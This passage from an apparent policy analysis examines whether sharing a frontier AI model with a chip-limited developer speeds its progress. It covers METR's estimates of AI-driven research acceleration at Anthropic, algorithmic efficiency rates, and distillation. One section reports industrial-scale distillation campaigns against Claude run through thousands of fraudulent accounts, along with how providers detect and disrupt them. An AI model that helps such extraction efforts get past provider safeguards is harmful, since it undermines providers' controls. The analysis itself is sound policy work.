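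With hosted access, the provider's model determines what share of tasks AI can do, and the provider's chips supply the AI labour, so the recipient is no longer limited by its own models or chips.

Once agents can decide well which experiments to run, they raise e as well as L. By Anthropic's account, they could not yet do this in the spring of 2026. In its April system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic attributed the acceleration to "engineering execution rather than research judgment".

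### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence on what agents do for an AI company. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their time added up to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

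METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

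METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and stresses how uncertain this is. It thinks other factors also contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

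Anthropic's private figures were close to METR's. The public version of its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2, though the company conceded that the true figure might be higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

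Outsiders cannot check the most important part of the case. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that even people who saw this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which a negotiator would most want to read. A provider in an access-for-restraint agreement would have the same reason for secrecy, because the recipient would be another AI developer.

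The public data also fit less dramatic explanations. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that now also covers METR's findings, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Nobody credited coding agents for that speedup, because they weren't good enough then. Anthropic's progress showed no such speedup until late 2025, so perhaps the same change in training reached Anthropic a year later. If so, a shared model would help a recipient much less than METR's figures suggest. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI explains the current pace, as opposed to the initial jump. The continued fast pace alone doesn't refute nostalgebraist's explanation, since OpenAI's fast pace also continued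 after its speedup.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, another commenter, dprkay (2026), had an AI model redraw METR's graph and found that the points fitted quite well with a one-off jump at the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The fit was done by eye and leaves out Anthropic's mid-sized models, but allowing for the jump reduces the lasting acceleration without eliminating it.

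### From doubled progress to a labour speed-up

If the pace of AI progress has doubled, AI must have sped up researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, estimates how much. Capability depends on training compute and on better methods, and only the methods benefit from faster researchers. Cotra reasons that better methods must have arrived perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a company needs ever more labour to keep up its new pace. Cotra's final estimate is a labour speed-up of about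 10 times, which Cotra calls very uncertain.

Cotra's result depends mostly on the squaring step, which in turn depends on the exponents. With Greenblatt's central values, labour must speed up by a factor of 3.5 to 7.4 for methods to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. The range is 2.7 to 4.8 if labour's exponent is 0.7, and 10 to 39 if it is 0.3. Cotra cites as support informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their own speed-up at about 12, but such reports deserve little weight. In a survey of AI users in May, METR (2026) found that people reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, and METR gave reasons to suspect that even those figures were too high. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

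In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, also of METR, used a more objective measure, the amount of code merged. Anthropic had reported that each contributor was merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. Under a Cobb-Douglas production function, a researcher's output then rises by a factor of √8, or 2.83. The estimate barely changes if coding and other work are instead complements or substitutes. If they are strong complements, researchers would spend less of their time coding as it got faster, so they could merge 8 times as much code only if AI sped up each hour of coding enormously, which would free a lot of time for other work. If they are substitutes, researchers would spend more of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up would explain the same amount of code.

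The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code more than important code. AI-written code may also be wordier, which Kwa calculates could lower the estimate to about 2, based on a rough figure from METR's earlier experiment. Kwa settles on about 2.5. But if AI makes non-coding work 1.3 times faster, the simple estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

Kwa's figure of 2.5 and Cotra's of 10 are only about four months apart and are hard to reconcile. For coding alone to produce a labour speed-up of 10 in Kwa's model, each contributor would have to merge 100 times as much code as before. If code output stayed at 8 times the old level, AI would have to make all other research work 12.5 times faster. Agents did improve over the summer, and Kwa's figure was meant to cover only coding agents, so the true figure may be somewhere in between. Factors other than labour may also explain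 part of the speed-up.

### Whether extra experiment compute did part of the work

A company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they suddenly have many more ideas to test. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this must have happened at Anthropic. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, each chip used for experiments becomes more valuable, and a company that can get more chips at a constant cost should also increase its experiment compute K-fold. With Greenblatt's exponents, labour then accounts for 55% of the joint gain and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% to AI and 36% to compute, leaving 20% unexplained. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives this breakdown and adds that METR ruled out faster growth in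 training compute but not in experiment compute.

The direction of the argument is convincing, but the claim that AI's share is below half is fragile. Under Tadepalli's method, a labour exponent of 0.7 raises AI's share to 56%. The cost of chips matters even more. Extra chips for experiments have to come from suppliers, training or paying customers, and each additional batch probably costs more than the last. By Barlark's account, Tadepalli concedes this and replies that AI's share would reach 80% only if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. That supports the claim that 80% is too high, but by the same reasoning AI's share reaches half if the marginal cost rises by only about 15% with every doubling, which is easy to believe in a chip shortage.

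Tadepalli's argument also changes the labour speed-up needed for methods to improve 2.5 times as fast. If labour alone caused the improvement, the speed-up had to be about 5.3. If experiment compute grew in step with labour, a speed-up of 2.5 would be enough, which is also Kwa's estimate. Staff reports of a speed-up of 12 fit badly with Tadepalli's account, because Anthropic would then have needed twelve times the experiment compute on top of its normal growth, when compute was already tripling each year by Kwa's figure.

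Knowing whether Anthropic's experiment compute grew faster after October 2025 than before would help a lot to settle this, but that number is unpublished. Growth at the earlier rate wouldn't count, since it was already part of the slower pace.

METR and Tadepalli may both be right, because they are answering different questions. If AI made it worthwhile to move chips into experiments, the resulting progress is in one sense due to AI. But Tadepalli's split is more useful for an access-for-restraint agreement, because the recipient would get the model without Anthropic's chips.

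### What carries over to a recipient with few chips

In a CES function, research speed per chip depends only on the ratio of labour to chips. A recipient with a tenth of Anthropic's chips per researcher therefore starts where Anthropic would be after a tenfold labour speed-up. If a shared model then multiplies the recipient's labour by 10, the recipient reaches the point where Anthropic would be after a hundredfold speed-up. METR's assessment covers the first part of this curve, and the recipient is on the part after it.

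This limits what anyone can conclude from Anthropic's experience. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a roughly twofold gain from extra labour rules out the strongest views about compute bottlenecks, but not a bottleneck that takes effect later, which he has always found more plausible. A recipient with few chips might already face a bottleneck that Anthropic would reach only later. Davidson also assumes that labour growth has accelerated but compute growth has not, an assumption Tadepalli disputes.

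The next table shows how much difference this makes. It assumes that better methods arrived 2.5 times as fast at Anthropic, and gives the research uplift that the same model would bring to a recipient with a tenth of the chips per researcher and no way to get more. (With these weights, σ = 0.5 is impossible if labour did everything, because the ceiling would be 2.22.)

| What happened at Anthropic | Recipient's uplift, σ = 0.7 | Recipient's uplift, σ = 1 |
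|---|---|---|
| Labour did it all | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Experiment compute grew in step with labour | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The same observation at Anthropic is compatible with anything from a modest gain for the recipient to one as large as Anthropic's own. The low figures favour the safeguard, and Tadepalli makes the related argument that his analysis strengthens the case for regulation restricting the compute used in research. But all four figures are calculated with e held at 1.

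The little public information about how Anthropic's staff use agents suggests that they use compute freely. Barlark quotes one researcher in METR's interviews who said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and another who felt held back only by ideas and compute, no longer by code. These habits make sense in a company with plenty of chips. They are evidence that agents increase the number of experiments, but very little evidence about whether agents could get more out of a fixed number. A recipient would need agents that use compute efficiently, which Anthropic has had less reason to develop.

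Some differences help the recipient. Because it is behind the frontier, many of the easy improvements are still ahead of it, so the last step in Cotra's calculation, in which ideas get harder to find, applies to it less. It can also move chips into experiments, as Anthropic did. A recipient that uses a third of its chips for experiments could triple its experiment compute by giving up everything else, which under Cobb-Douglas would make research 1.6 times faster before counting any help from the model. But recipients may have little room to do this, because a company that already spends most of its compute on exploration has little left to move. Denain and Wu, who studied the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai after their stock market listings, stress that the final training run is only the last step in a long and expensive process of exploration.

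### Testing agents on a small compute budget

There is little direct evidence on agents that have to do research with few chips. The closest is from METR's September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, which included a Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible (METR, 2026). This was one of a handful of tests that only supplemented METR's main evidence, which came from Anthropic and consisted of scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview.

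A speedrun under a budget is the right kind of task, but a single score cannot show whether an agent did well because it thought for longer (labour) or because it ran better tests (e). The agent might also remember published solutions from the contest, and a trick that works on a tiny model may fail on a large one.

A better experiment would vary labour and compute separately. The provider could give the same agent an unpublished research problem many times, with different amounts of thinking and of chip time for experiments, and measure how fast it makes progress. Suppose the smallest chip budget leaves the agent as short of compute as the recipient would be. Ten times as much thinking should then make progress about 11% faster if σ is 0.5, 67% faster if it is 0.7, and more than three times as fast under Cobb-Douglas. These predictions differ enough that even a noisy experiment could distinguish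 them. To find e, the provider would run an older and a newer agent with the same amount of thinking and measure how much chip time the newer one needs to match the older one's results. If it needs half as much, e has doubled.

Ho and Whitfill's proposal to assign compute budgets at random to human researchers would answer a similar question, but agents are much easier to study. A company can start hundreds of copies from the same point, whereas a person who has solved a problem can't start over without knowing the solution. The best ideas from the small runs would still need a test at larger scale, and someone would have to check that the agents had made real progress rather than just inflated the score.

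The answer would soon be out of date. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Even if σ were stable, a provider would have to measure e again for each new model before the recipient could use it.

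## How efficiency gains stretch a fixed stock of chips

A recipient that never gets another chip can still train better models every year, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Better agents help it learn more from each experiment, while more efficient algorithms also let its final training runs produce more capable models. How long a chip shortage provides protection therefore depends on how fast efficiency improves, and published estimates range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year.

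### Estimating the rate

Researchers estimate the rate by tracking how much training compute developers need to reach a given level of capability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the best-known early estimate, covers models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the compute needed fell about threefold a year. That figure is now mostly of historical interest because it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the progress since then has come from later stages, in which developers use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems and write code.

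Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so no single test covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty on one common scale, so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. They then related capability to compute:

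capability = k · ln(training compute) + q

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and q measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each family share the same training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, q rose by 0.297 a year. Better algorithms therefore raised capability each year as much as multiplying compute by about 6 (e^(0.297/0.168)) would have.

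The sixfold figure is much less certain than it looks, because k is in the exponent. The first two Llama families give rates of five and four times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives twenty. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Across all three families, the plausible range is 1 to 50 times a year. The central estimate rose to nine times a year when they looked at the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models.

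### Why catching up looks faster

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives much higher figures. It estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability level falls once some model has reached it. For each of several levels, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. A weighted average of the slopes gives a reduction of about sixtyfold a year, and the median gives sixteenfold. The author expected about a twentyfold reduction the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

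A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objects that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, drive the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When a wasteful model is the first to reach a capability level, the next developer can easily match it with far less compute, which makes the fitted line steep. The commenter expects that without these models the method would give results similar to earlier work. That may overstate their effect, since dropping two data points lowers the weighted average from about 58-fold to 44-fold and leaves the median unchanged.

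For an access-for-restraint agreement, the objection matters more as a warning that the savings depend on the original model. The compute needed to match a model falls more slowly if its developer already trained it efficiently, because there is less left to save. A provider should therefore consider how efficiently it trained its own model before choosing what rate of decline to assume. Anthropic, for one, believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If it does, sixtyfold would be a poor guide to how soon others could match its models.

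The higher estimates could also include savings that don't come from better algorithms. Distilled models appear to need little training compute because their totals leave out the compute used for the stronger model they learned from, so Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their data.

### A recipient with a hundredth of the compute

Suppose a provider used 10^26 operations to train a model, and the recipient's largest possible run is 10^24, roughly what a thousand H100s can do in a month. The recipient can match the model once efficiency has improved a hundredfold. The waiting time in years is the logarithm of the shortage divided by the logarithm of the annual gain:

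years = ln(100) / ln(annual gain)

The table gives the result for this shortage and for two others.

| Recipient's largest run, as a share of the original | 3× a year | 6× a year | 16× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| A hundredth | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| A thousandth | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |

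If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a provider that wants to add a year of delay has to make the recipient's largest run six times smaller, so export controls would have to tighten drastically to add a modest delay. Uncertainty about the rate matters as much as the size of the shortage. A recipient with a hundredth of the compute would wait 6.6 years at the low end of MIRI's 80% interval for the rate and about ten months at the high end.

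These are waiting times for a fixed level of capability, and the provider will have moved on by the time the recipient reaches it. Ho and colleagues estimate that with constant training compute, better algorithms alone add about 0.3 units of capability a year on their scale. The frontier has been rising by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, because the leading developers have had both better algorithms and more compute. A recipient with constant compute would therefore fall a further five and a half months behind each year, even if it had access to every new method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also reports that the best score on Epoch's capability scale rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two.

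A growing lag helps a provider that only wants to stay ahead. But if the danger is a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, the lag offers no protection once the recipient has reached that fixed level of capability.

### Frontier models trained with less than 10^26 operations

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed how little compute some recent frontier models had needed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. (The article is mainly about pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts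 text, as a possible basis for limits on AI development.)

Other estimates also give algorithms the larger share, though by less than "dominated" might suggest. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of overall AI progress to algorithms. Ho and colleagues attribute 0.3 units out of 0.55 to them, a little over half.

A run of 10^26 operations takes about 100,000 H100s for a month, or 33,000 for three months. The 231,000 H100-equivalents that earlier counts placed in China's large clusters could do it in two weeks if all of them could work on one run. China as a whole is therefore nowhere near a hundredfold short of compute for a run of this size. Chinese companies share the country's chips and use them for much else, so a single company may be very short of compute. But under an agreement with a state, the government could pool chips for one project. The hundredfold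 example fits a small state or a start-up much better than it fits China.

If a large recipient has enough chips for the final run but cannot produce an equally good model, it must be missing something else, such as the training methods, the data or the experiments that led to them. Kaplan's two statements are therefore compatible, because a developer can need relatively little compute for the final run but a great deal to work out how to do it.

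In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter argues that the disclosure is bad news for most proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish their algorithms on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If clusters below the monitoring threshold can already train frontier models, publishing the algorithms is no longer safe. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's wording leaves open the possibility that its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26. That is a fair reading of "most", but a recipient could be dangerous without matching the world's strongest model.

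Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion about regulation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss some capable models, and that since June the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets only about fifteen months of progress. McCandlish also said regulators should consider a model's actual capabilities and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single training runs.

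Ho and colleagues and MIRI both based their efficiency estimates on outside estimates of training compute, which McCandlish said have generally been too high for Anthropic. If outsiders overestimated by the same factor every year, the models were more efficient than estimated, but the rate of improvement was the same. If the error grew over time, efficiency has been improving faster than the published estimates suggest.

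### Gains that appear only in large training runs

The table assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To try to reproduce that gain, they removed innovations one at a time from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed.

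Most of the innovations tested made little difference. Together, they reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Even including published estimates for innovations that could not be tested, such as better data, the total reduction at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

Larger training runs explained most of the missing gain. Before the transformer, the standard language model was the LSTM, a neural network that processes text one piece at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of both types at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. When they extrapolated to a typical large compute budget for 2023, the switch to transformers and early ways of scaling them increased efficiency by a factor of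 352. Later researchers found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes accounted for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain they could reconstruct.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* had reached the opposite conclusion. Its statistical fit to historical data found that methods had improved only negligibly at using large amounts of compute. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are more convincing on this point, because compute and algorithms improved together in the historical data and their effects are hard to separate. But their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 depends on a long extrapolation.

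How much a recipient benefits from a more efficient method depends on the gain at the size of training run it can carry out. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A method called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text, might save 10% of the compute at 10^20 operations but make training four times as efficient at 10^25. A recipient limited to small runs would then gain little from a method that gave a provider with large runs a fourfold improvement.

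This could make the wait much longer. Suppose the provider's efficiency improves sixfold a year, but the recipient gets only half of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The recipient's efficiency then improves about 2.4-fold a year, and a hundredfold shortage lasts 5.1 years instead of 2.6. If the recipient got only the 12% that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to innovations that work at every scale, the shortage would last 21 years.

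But that last figure is far too high for the recipient in the example. Its 10^24 operations are almost eighty times the 2023 budget to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated, so it would get the full benefit of transformers and every other innovation they studied. Limiting the recipient's compute protects the provider only from innovations that need more than 10^24 operations to be useful, and nobody has published how many recent innovations do. The protection is much more reliable against a recipient with dozens of chips than against one with thousands.

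*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme version of this limit. In the usual model, capability equals A·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. In the extreme version, capability equals min(A, T)·T, so better algorithms help only until A reaches T, and further progress then requires more compute. A recipient with a fixed T would eventually stop improving, even if it kept finding better algorithms.

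The same paper offers another explanation for the finding, which is that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were scaling up and looking for such methods. This should worry a provider, because a recipient that cannot scale up has a strong reason to look for methods that work in small runs, and a shared model would help it search. Past progress at companies with growing budgets may therefore understate what a determined developer can do with a fixed budget.

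Davidson thinks the whole effect is small for a leading AI company. He guesses that such companies compare each new method with the one they were using a few months earlier, in runs of nearly the same size, so they can use most of the gains they record. This is reasonable for a company that measures progress in its own runs, but less relevant to a recipient that relies on a rate the provider measured in runs a hundred times larger.

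### Methods that developers keep secret

A recipient can use a method only if it knows about it. The published rates come from the most efficient or most capable models by any developer, and those developers share less than they used to. When a provider holds the record for reaching some level with the least compute, the estimate shows how little compute that provider would need to do it again, and others may be unable to match it. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show how seriously companies take secrecy. Leading companies usually keep even the size of their training runs secret, and McCandlish accepted that publishing Anthropic's would harm the company competitively.

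If every new method reaches the recipient a year late, and the recipient makes no progress on its own, each waiting time in the table increases by a year. For a recipient with a hundredth of the compute, that would nearly double the wait if efficiency grows sixtyfold a year, but add less than a quarter if it grows threefold.

Secret methods eventually spread as staff change jobs and companies publish some of their work. A shared model may also leak what it learned from internal research, and a method is easier to rediscover once people know it exists. It is hard to judge how much of the delay from secrecy would remain under an agreement, because companies do not disclose how many of their methods are secret.

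### What happens when experiment compute stops growing

If secrecy works, the recipient has to find its own improvements, and that takes experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that algorithmic progress itself depends on growing compute. In their model, algorithmic efficiency A improves according to:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is experiment compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency. The exponent λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as methods improve. The growth rate of A eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, so halving the growth rate of E also halves the long-run growth rate of A.

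Whitfill and colleagues use this result to forecast METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. Based on OpenAI's spending plans, they expect its compute growth to slow around 2028. They calculate that agents would then complete half of month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% of them seven years later than if the trend simply continued. The forecast starts from an older trend in which the time horizon doubled every seven months. The time horizon has since grown faster, but the argument about compute does not depend on the dates.

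A recipient with a fixed stock of chips is a more extreme case, because its experiment compute does not grow at all. Its algorithms would still improve, but more slowly each year. Suppose its efficiency initially grows at a rate of sixfold a year and β is 0.5, so that the pace halves every time efficiency quadruples. Efficiency would then rise only 3.6-fold in the first year and take ten years to reach a hundredfold gain, instead of the 2.6 years it would take at a constant sixfold pace. This is the strongest theoretical argument for relying on scarce chips, since it suggests that a shortage slows the recipient's algorithmic progress as well as limiting its training runs.

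The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested one of its predictions on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that the time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both. They acknowledge that other models would predict the same thing, and the test does not directly address experiment compute. They also assume that research labour makes no difference, which simplifies the mathematics but rules out from the start the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips.

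This model leaves out labour, which an access-for-restraint agreement supplies through the shared AI model. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add labour in a Cobb-Douglas function, so that growth in labour can sustain algorithmic progress when compute is flat. Suppose labour has a weight of 0.55, as in the earlier examples, and both inputs used to grow at the same rate. If the recipient's compute stops growing but the provider keeps improving the shared model so that labour grows as before, efficiency still improves about 2.7-fold a year, and the hundredfold gain takes 4.7 years. A provider that upgraded the shared model at every release would therefore remove much of the slowdown caused by the chip shortage.

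McCandlish also expects progress to accelerate as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs do not get much larger. Gundlach and colleagues, whose view is closer to that of Whitfill and colleagues, warn that limits on compute could slow the discovery of new methods, because a method that works well at large scale may look useless in a small test. Both views could be right about different developers, because Anthropic has plenty of compute for experiments even when its final training runs are modest, whereas a developer that receives access to a model in exchange for restraint would not.

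### Distillation

A recipient with access to the provider's model (the teacher) can distil it instead of discovering everything for itself. The recipient writes or generates many prompts, collects the teacher's answers, removes the bad ones, and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar answers. It can also have the teacher write out its reasoning, create new tasks for the student to practise on, or grade the student's attempts.

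AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Unauthorised distillation now also happens on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Google and OpenAI also said that month that Chinese companies were harvesting their models, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

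The campaigns grew quickly. Anthropic first attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to Lawfare. By September, it was attributing 151 million exchanges between May and July to them, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The periods overlap, so the two figures should not be added together. Traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

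In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI name six Chinese AI companies and describe distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies say that DeepSeek used distillation to reduce its compute and research costs, and that its widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained through distillation. But they do not say how much compute distillation saved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

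#### How much compute it could replace

Training a student on the teacher's answers takes about six operations per parameter for every token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. If each of the 151 million exchanges yielded 10,000 tokens and the student used 100 billion parameters for each token, one pass through the data would take about 9 × 10^23 operations, or a little less than a month on a thousand H100s. With 1,000 tokens per exchange, it would take about three days. A recipient with few chips could therefore train on the data from even the largest reported campaign.

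The recipient saves compute by skipping work the provider has already done. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, most of them poor, and learns from the ones that succeed. The recipient can copy the successful results instead of repeating the search. The recipient also avoids many of the experiments needed to find a training recipe that works.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift from conventional models to reasoning models was worth about ten times as much pretraining compute, which gives a rough idea of the possible saving. If copying the teacher's reasoning gave a recipient all of that benefit, its hundredfold shortage would become tenfold. With efficiency gains of sixfold a year, it would then match the original model in 1.3 years instead of 2.6. If distillation were worth only a factor of three, the wait would be just under two years.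 Neither figure is a measurement. A student that copies a reasoning model also needs more of the recipient's chips each time it runs, because it generates long reasoning before it answers.

Anthropic claims that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chips, because extracting capabilities on a large scale also requires advanced chips. This is partly right, because the student must already be a capable model to learn much from the teacher's answers, and pretraining it takes a lot of compute. If the teacher only grades the student's attempts, the student has to make those attempts on the recipient's chips. But the teacher runs on the provider's chips, and the calculation above suggests that learning from finished answers takes little compute. Anthropic also has an interest in the case for restricting chips, since it competes with the companies it accuses and has consistently supported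 export controls.

Anthropic makes a stronger argument when it says that distillation distorts the evidence about export controls. If a company with few chips catches up quickly, an observer might conclude that better algorithms made up for the shortage, even though some of the improvement came from a competitor's model. Estimates that include such companies would then overstate how fast a recipient could progress without access to such a model. But a recipient under an access-for-restraint agreement would have access, so the faster rates may describe its situation quite well.

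#### Where it stops helping

A student model that only copies its teacher is unlikely to become much better than the teacher, and it may be worse on anything the prompts did not cover. Anthropic found that the distillation campaigns concentrated on its models' most distinctive abilities, such as coding, using tools and working as agents. To surpass the teacher, a recipient would need to run its own reinforcement learning and experiments, which the chip shortage would again slow down. Distillation also does not reveal how the provider trained the teacher. It provides a one-time reduction in the compute needed to reach a known level of capability, but does not make efficiency grow faster every year.

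The known level rises whenever the provider shares a better model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. If an agreement promised the recipient each new release, the student could keep improving as the frontier advanced, though it would remain behind, for as long as the access lasted.

The recipient can also keep using a student model after the agreement ends. The provider can cut off access to the teacher, but the recipient still has the student's weights and can run as many copies as its chips allow. If the student is good at AI research, the recipient has its own source of research labour. Unlike hosted access to the teacher, though, running the student uses chips that the recipient could otherwise use for experiments.

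Providers can make distillation harder. Anthropic looks for many coordinated accounts sending repetitive prompts about one narrow ability, and the security agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Both methods work less well on a recipient with a legitimate account. The recipient doesn't need fake identities, and altering its answers would break the provider's promise if the suspicion was wrong. Ordinary use also produces training data, because an agent that spends a week fixing the recipient's code leaves a complete record of how it did so. A provider can hide the model's detailed reasoning and limit the recipient's tokens, but a limit low enough to prevent distillation might make the access worth too little for the recipient to accept restraint in return.

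## How a recipient can add compute: smuggling, renting, buying and making chips

The calculations so far assume that the recipient's stock of chips is fixed. A real recipient could smuggle chips, rent them in other countries, buy them if export rules change, or make its own. China has done all four. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every AI chip that Chinese organisations can use. Its April 2026 estimate is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than half of them smuggled or rented. A provider that counted only lawful sales and factory output would miss the smuggled and rented chips.

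### Smuggling

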